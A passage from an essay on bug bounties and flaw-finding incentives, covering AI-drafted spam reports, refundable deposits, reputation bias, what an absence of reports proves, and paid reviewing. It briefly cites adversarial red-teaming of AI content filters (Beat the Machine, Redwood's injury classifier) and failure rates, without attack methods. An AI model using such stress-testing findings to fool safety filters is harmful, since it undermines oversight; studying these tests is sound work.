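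AI models make this imbalance worse because they make reports quicker to write. Suppose a valid report earns $500, and a hunter thinks a report drafted by a model has a 1% chance of being valid. Submitting it is worth $5 on average, which is a good return on a minute's work. If each report takes half an hour to check and the reviewer's time is worth $60 an hour, reviewing costs $3,000 for every valid report. The same model may help a skilled hunter find flaws that nobody would otherwise notice, so rejecting every report written with AI could discard some of the best ones.

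A refundable deposit would make hunters more selective. If they lost $20 for each invalid report, submitting would pay only when the chance of success was above

$20 / ($500 + $20),

or about 4%, even if writing the report took no time at all. This is the earlier threshold for reporting a doubtful flaw, with the deposit as the fine *F*. To push the threshold up to 50%, the deposit would have to equal the bounty. Large deposits would also deter honest people who have little money, or who do not trust the reviewer to judge them fairly.

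Reviewers can instead give priority to people with a good record. This costs almost nothing and probably saves time, but it can prejudice their decisions. *From Reviewers' Lens* therefore also examined whether a reporter's reputation influences decisions that should depend on the report alone. If it does, newcomers have less reason to take part, and a bounty loses the advantage of being open to everyone.

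### What an unclaimed bounty proves

That openness is the best reason to offer a bounty. An employer who pays by the hour has to decide in advance who is likely to be good at finding flaws. With a bounty, people who know about a rare kind of flaw can come forward, and the sponsor pays only those who find one. The student who found the spreadsheet error in Reinhart and Rogoff's paper would have been an unlikely choice to review the work of two well-known economists.

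A weakness of bounties and contests is that the sponsor does not control where people look. Workers in the first versions of *Beat the Machine* looked for harmless pages because those were easier to find, so the company learned little about the hate speech its model had missed. People who find nothing usually have no reason to report what they examined. A sponsor who receives no reports cannot tell whether 50 experts examined the /safedir function and found it sound or nobody opened it.

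A short calculation shows how much this matters. Let *h* be the chance that a product has a serious flaw before anyone looks, *s* the chance that a competent person examines the right part of it, and *r* the chance that this person finds and reports the flaw if it is there. If nobody reports anything, the remaining chance of a serious flaw is

*h*(1 − *sr*) / (1 − *hsr*).

Suppose *h* is 50% and *r* is 60%. If somebody definitely looked, the absence of a report reduces the chance of a flaw from 50% to 29%. If there was only a 20% chance that anybody looked, the chance of a flaw falls only to 47%. A larger bounty would make the absence of a report more informative if it attracted more people to the right part of the product, but the sponsor would still have to guess how many people had looked there.

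ERROR addresses part of this problem by publishing reviewers' reports and paying reviewers for checking a paper even if they find nothing. Readers can therefore learn that Poldrack examined only a tenth of the studies in Wessel's survey. If five of the surveyed studies had each contributed a mistake, and he had picked his tenth at random, he would have had a 59% chance of missing all five. The sponsor of an ordinary bounty could similarly pay a small fee for a record of what people tested, but would have to verify that they had done the tests.

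The time people spend searching is also informative. Redwood's contractors found a failure in the improved filter about every 26 minutes, so ten hours of similar work should have produced about 23. Finding none in that time would have been strong evidence that the filter had become harder to fool, but weaker evidence about how it handles ordinary stories. On a random sample containing 2,447 injuries, the filter missed two both before and after training on the contractors' failures, even though it had become twice as hard to fool on purpose.
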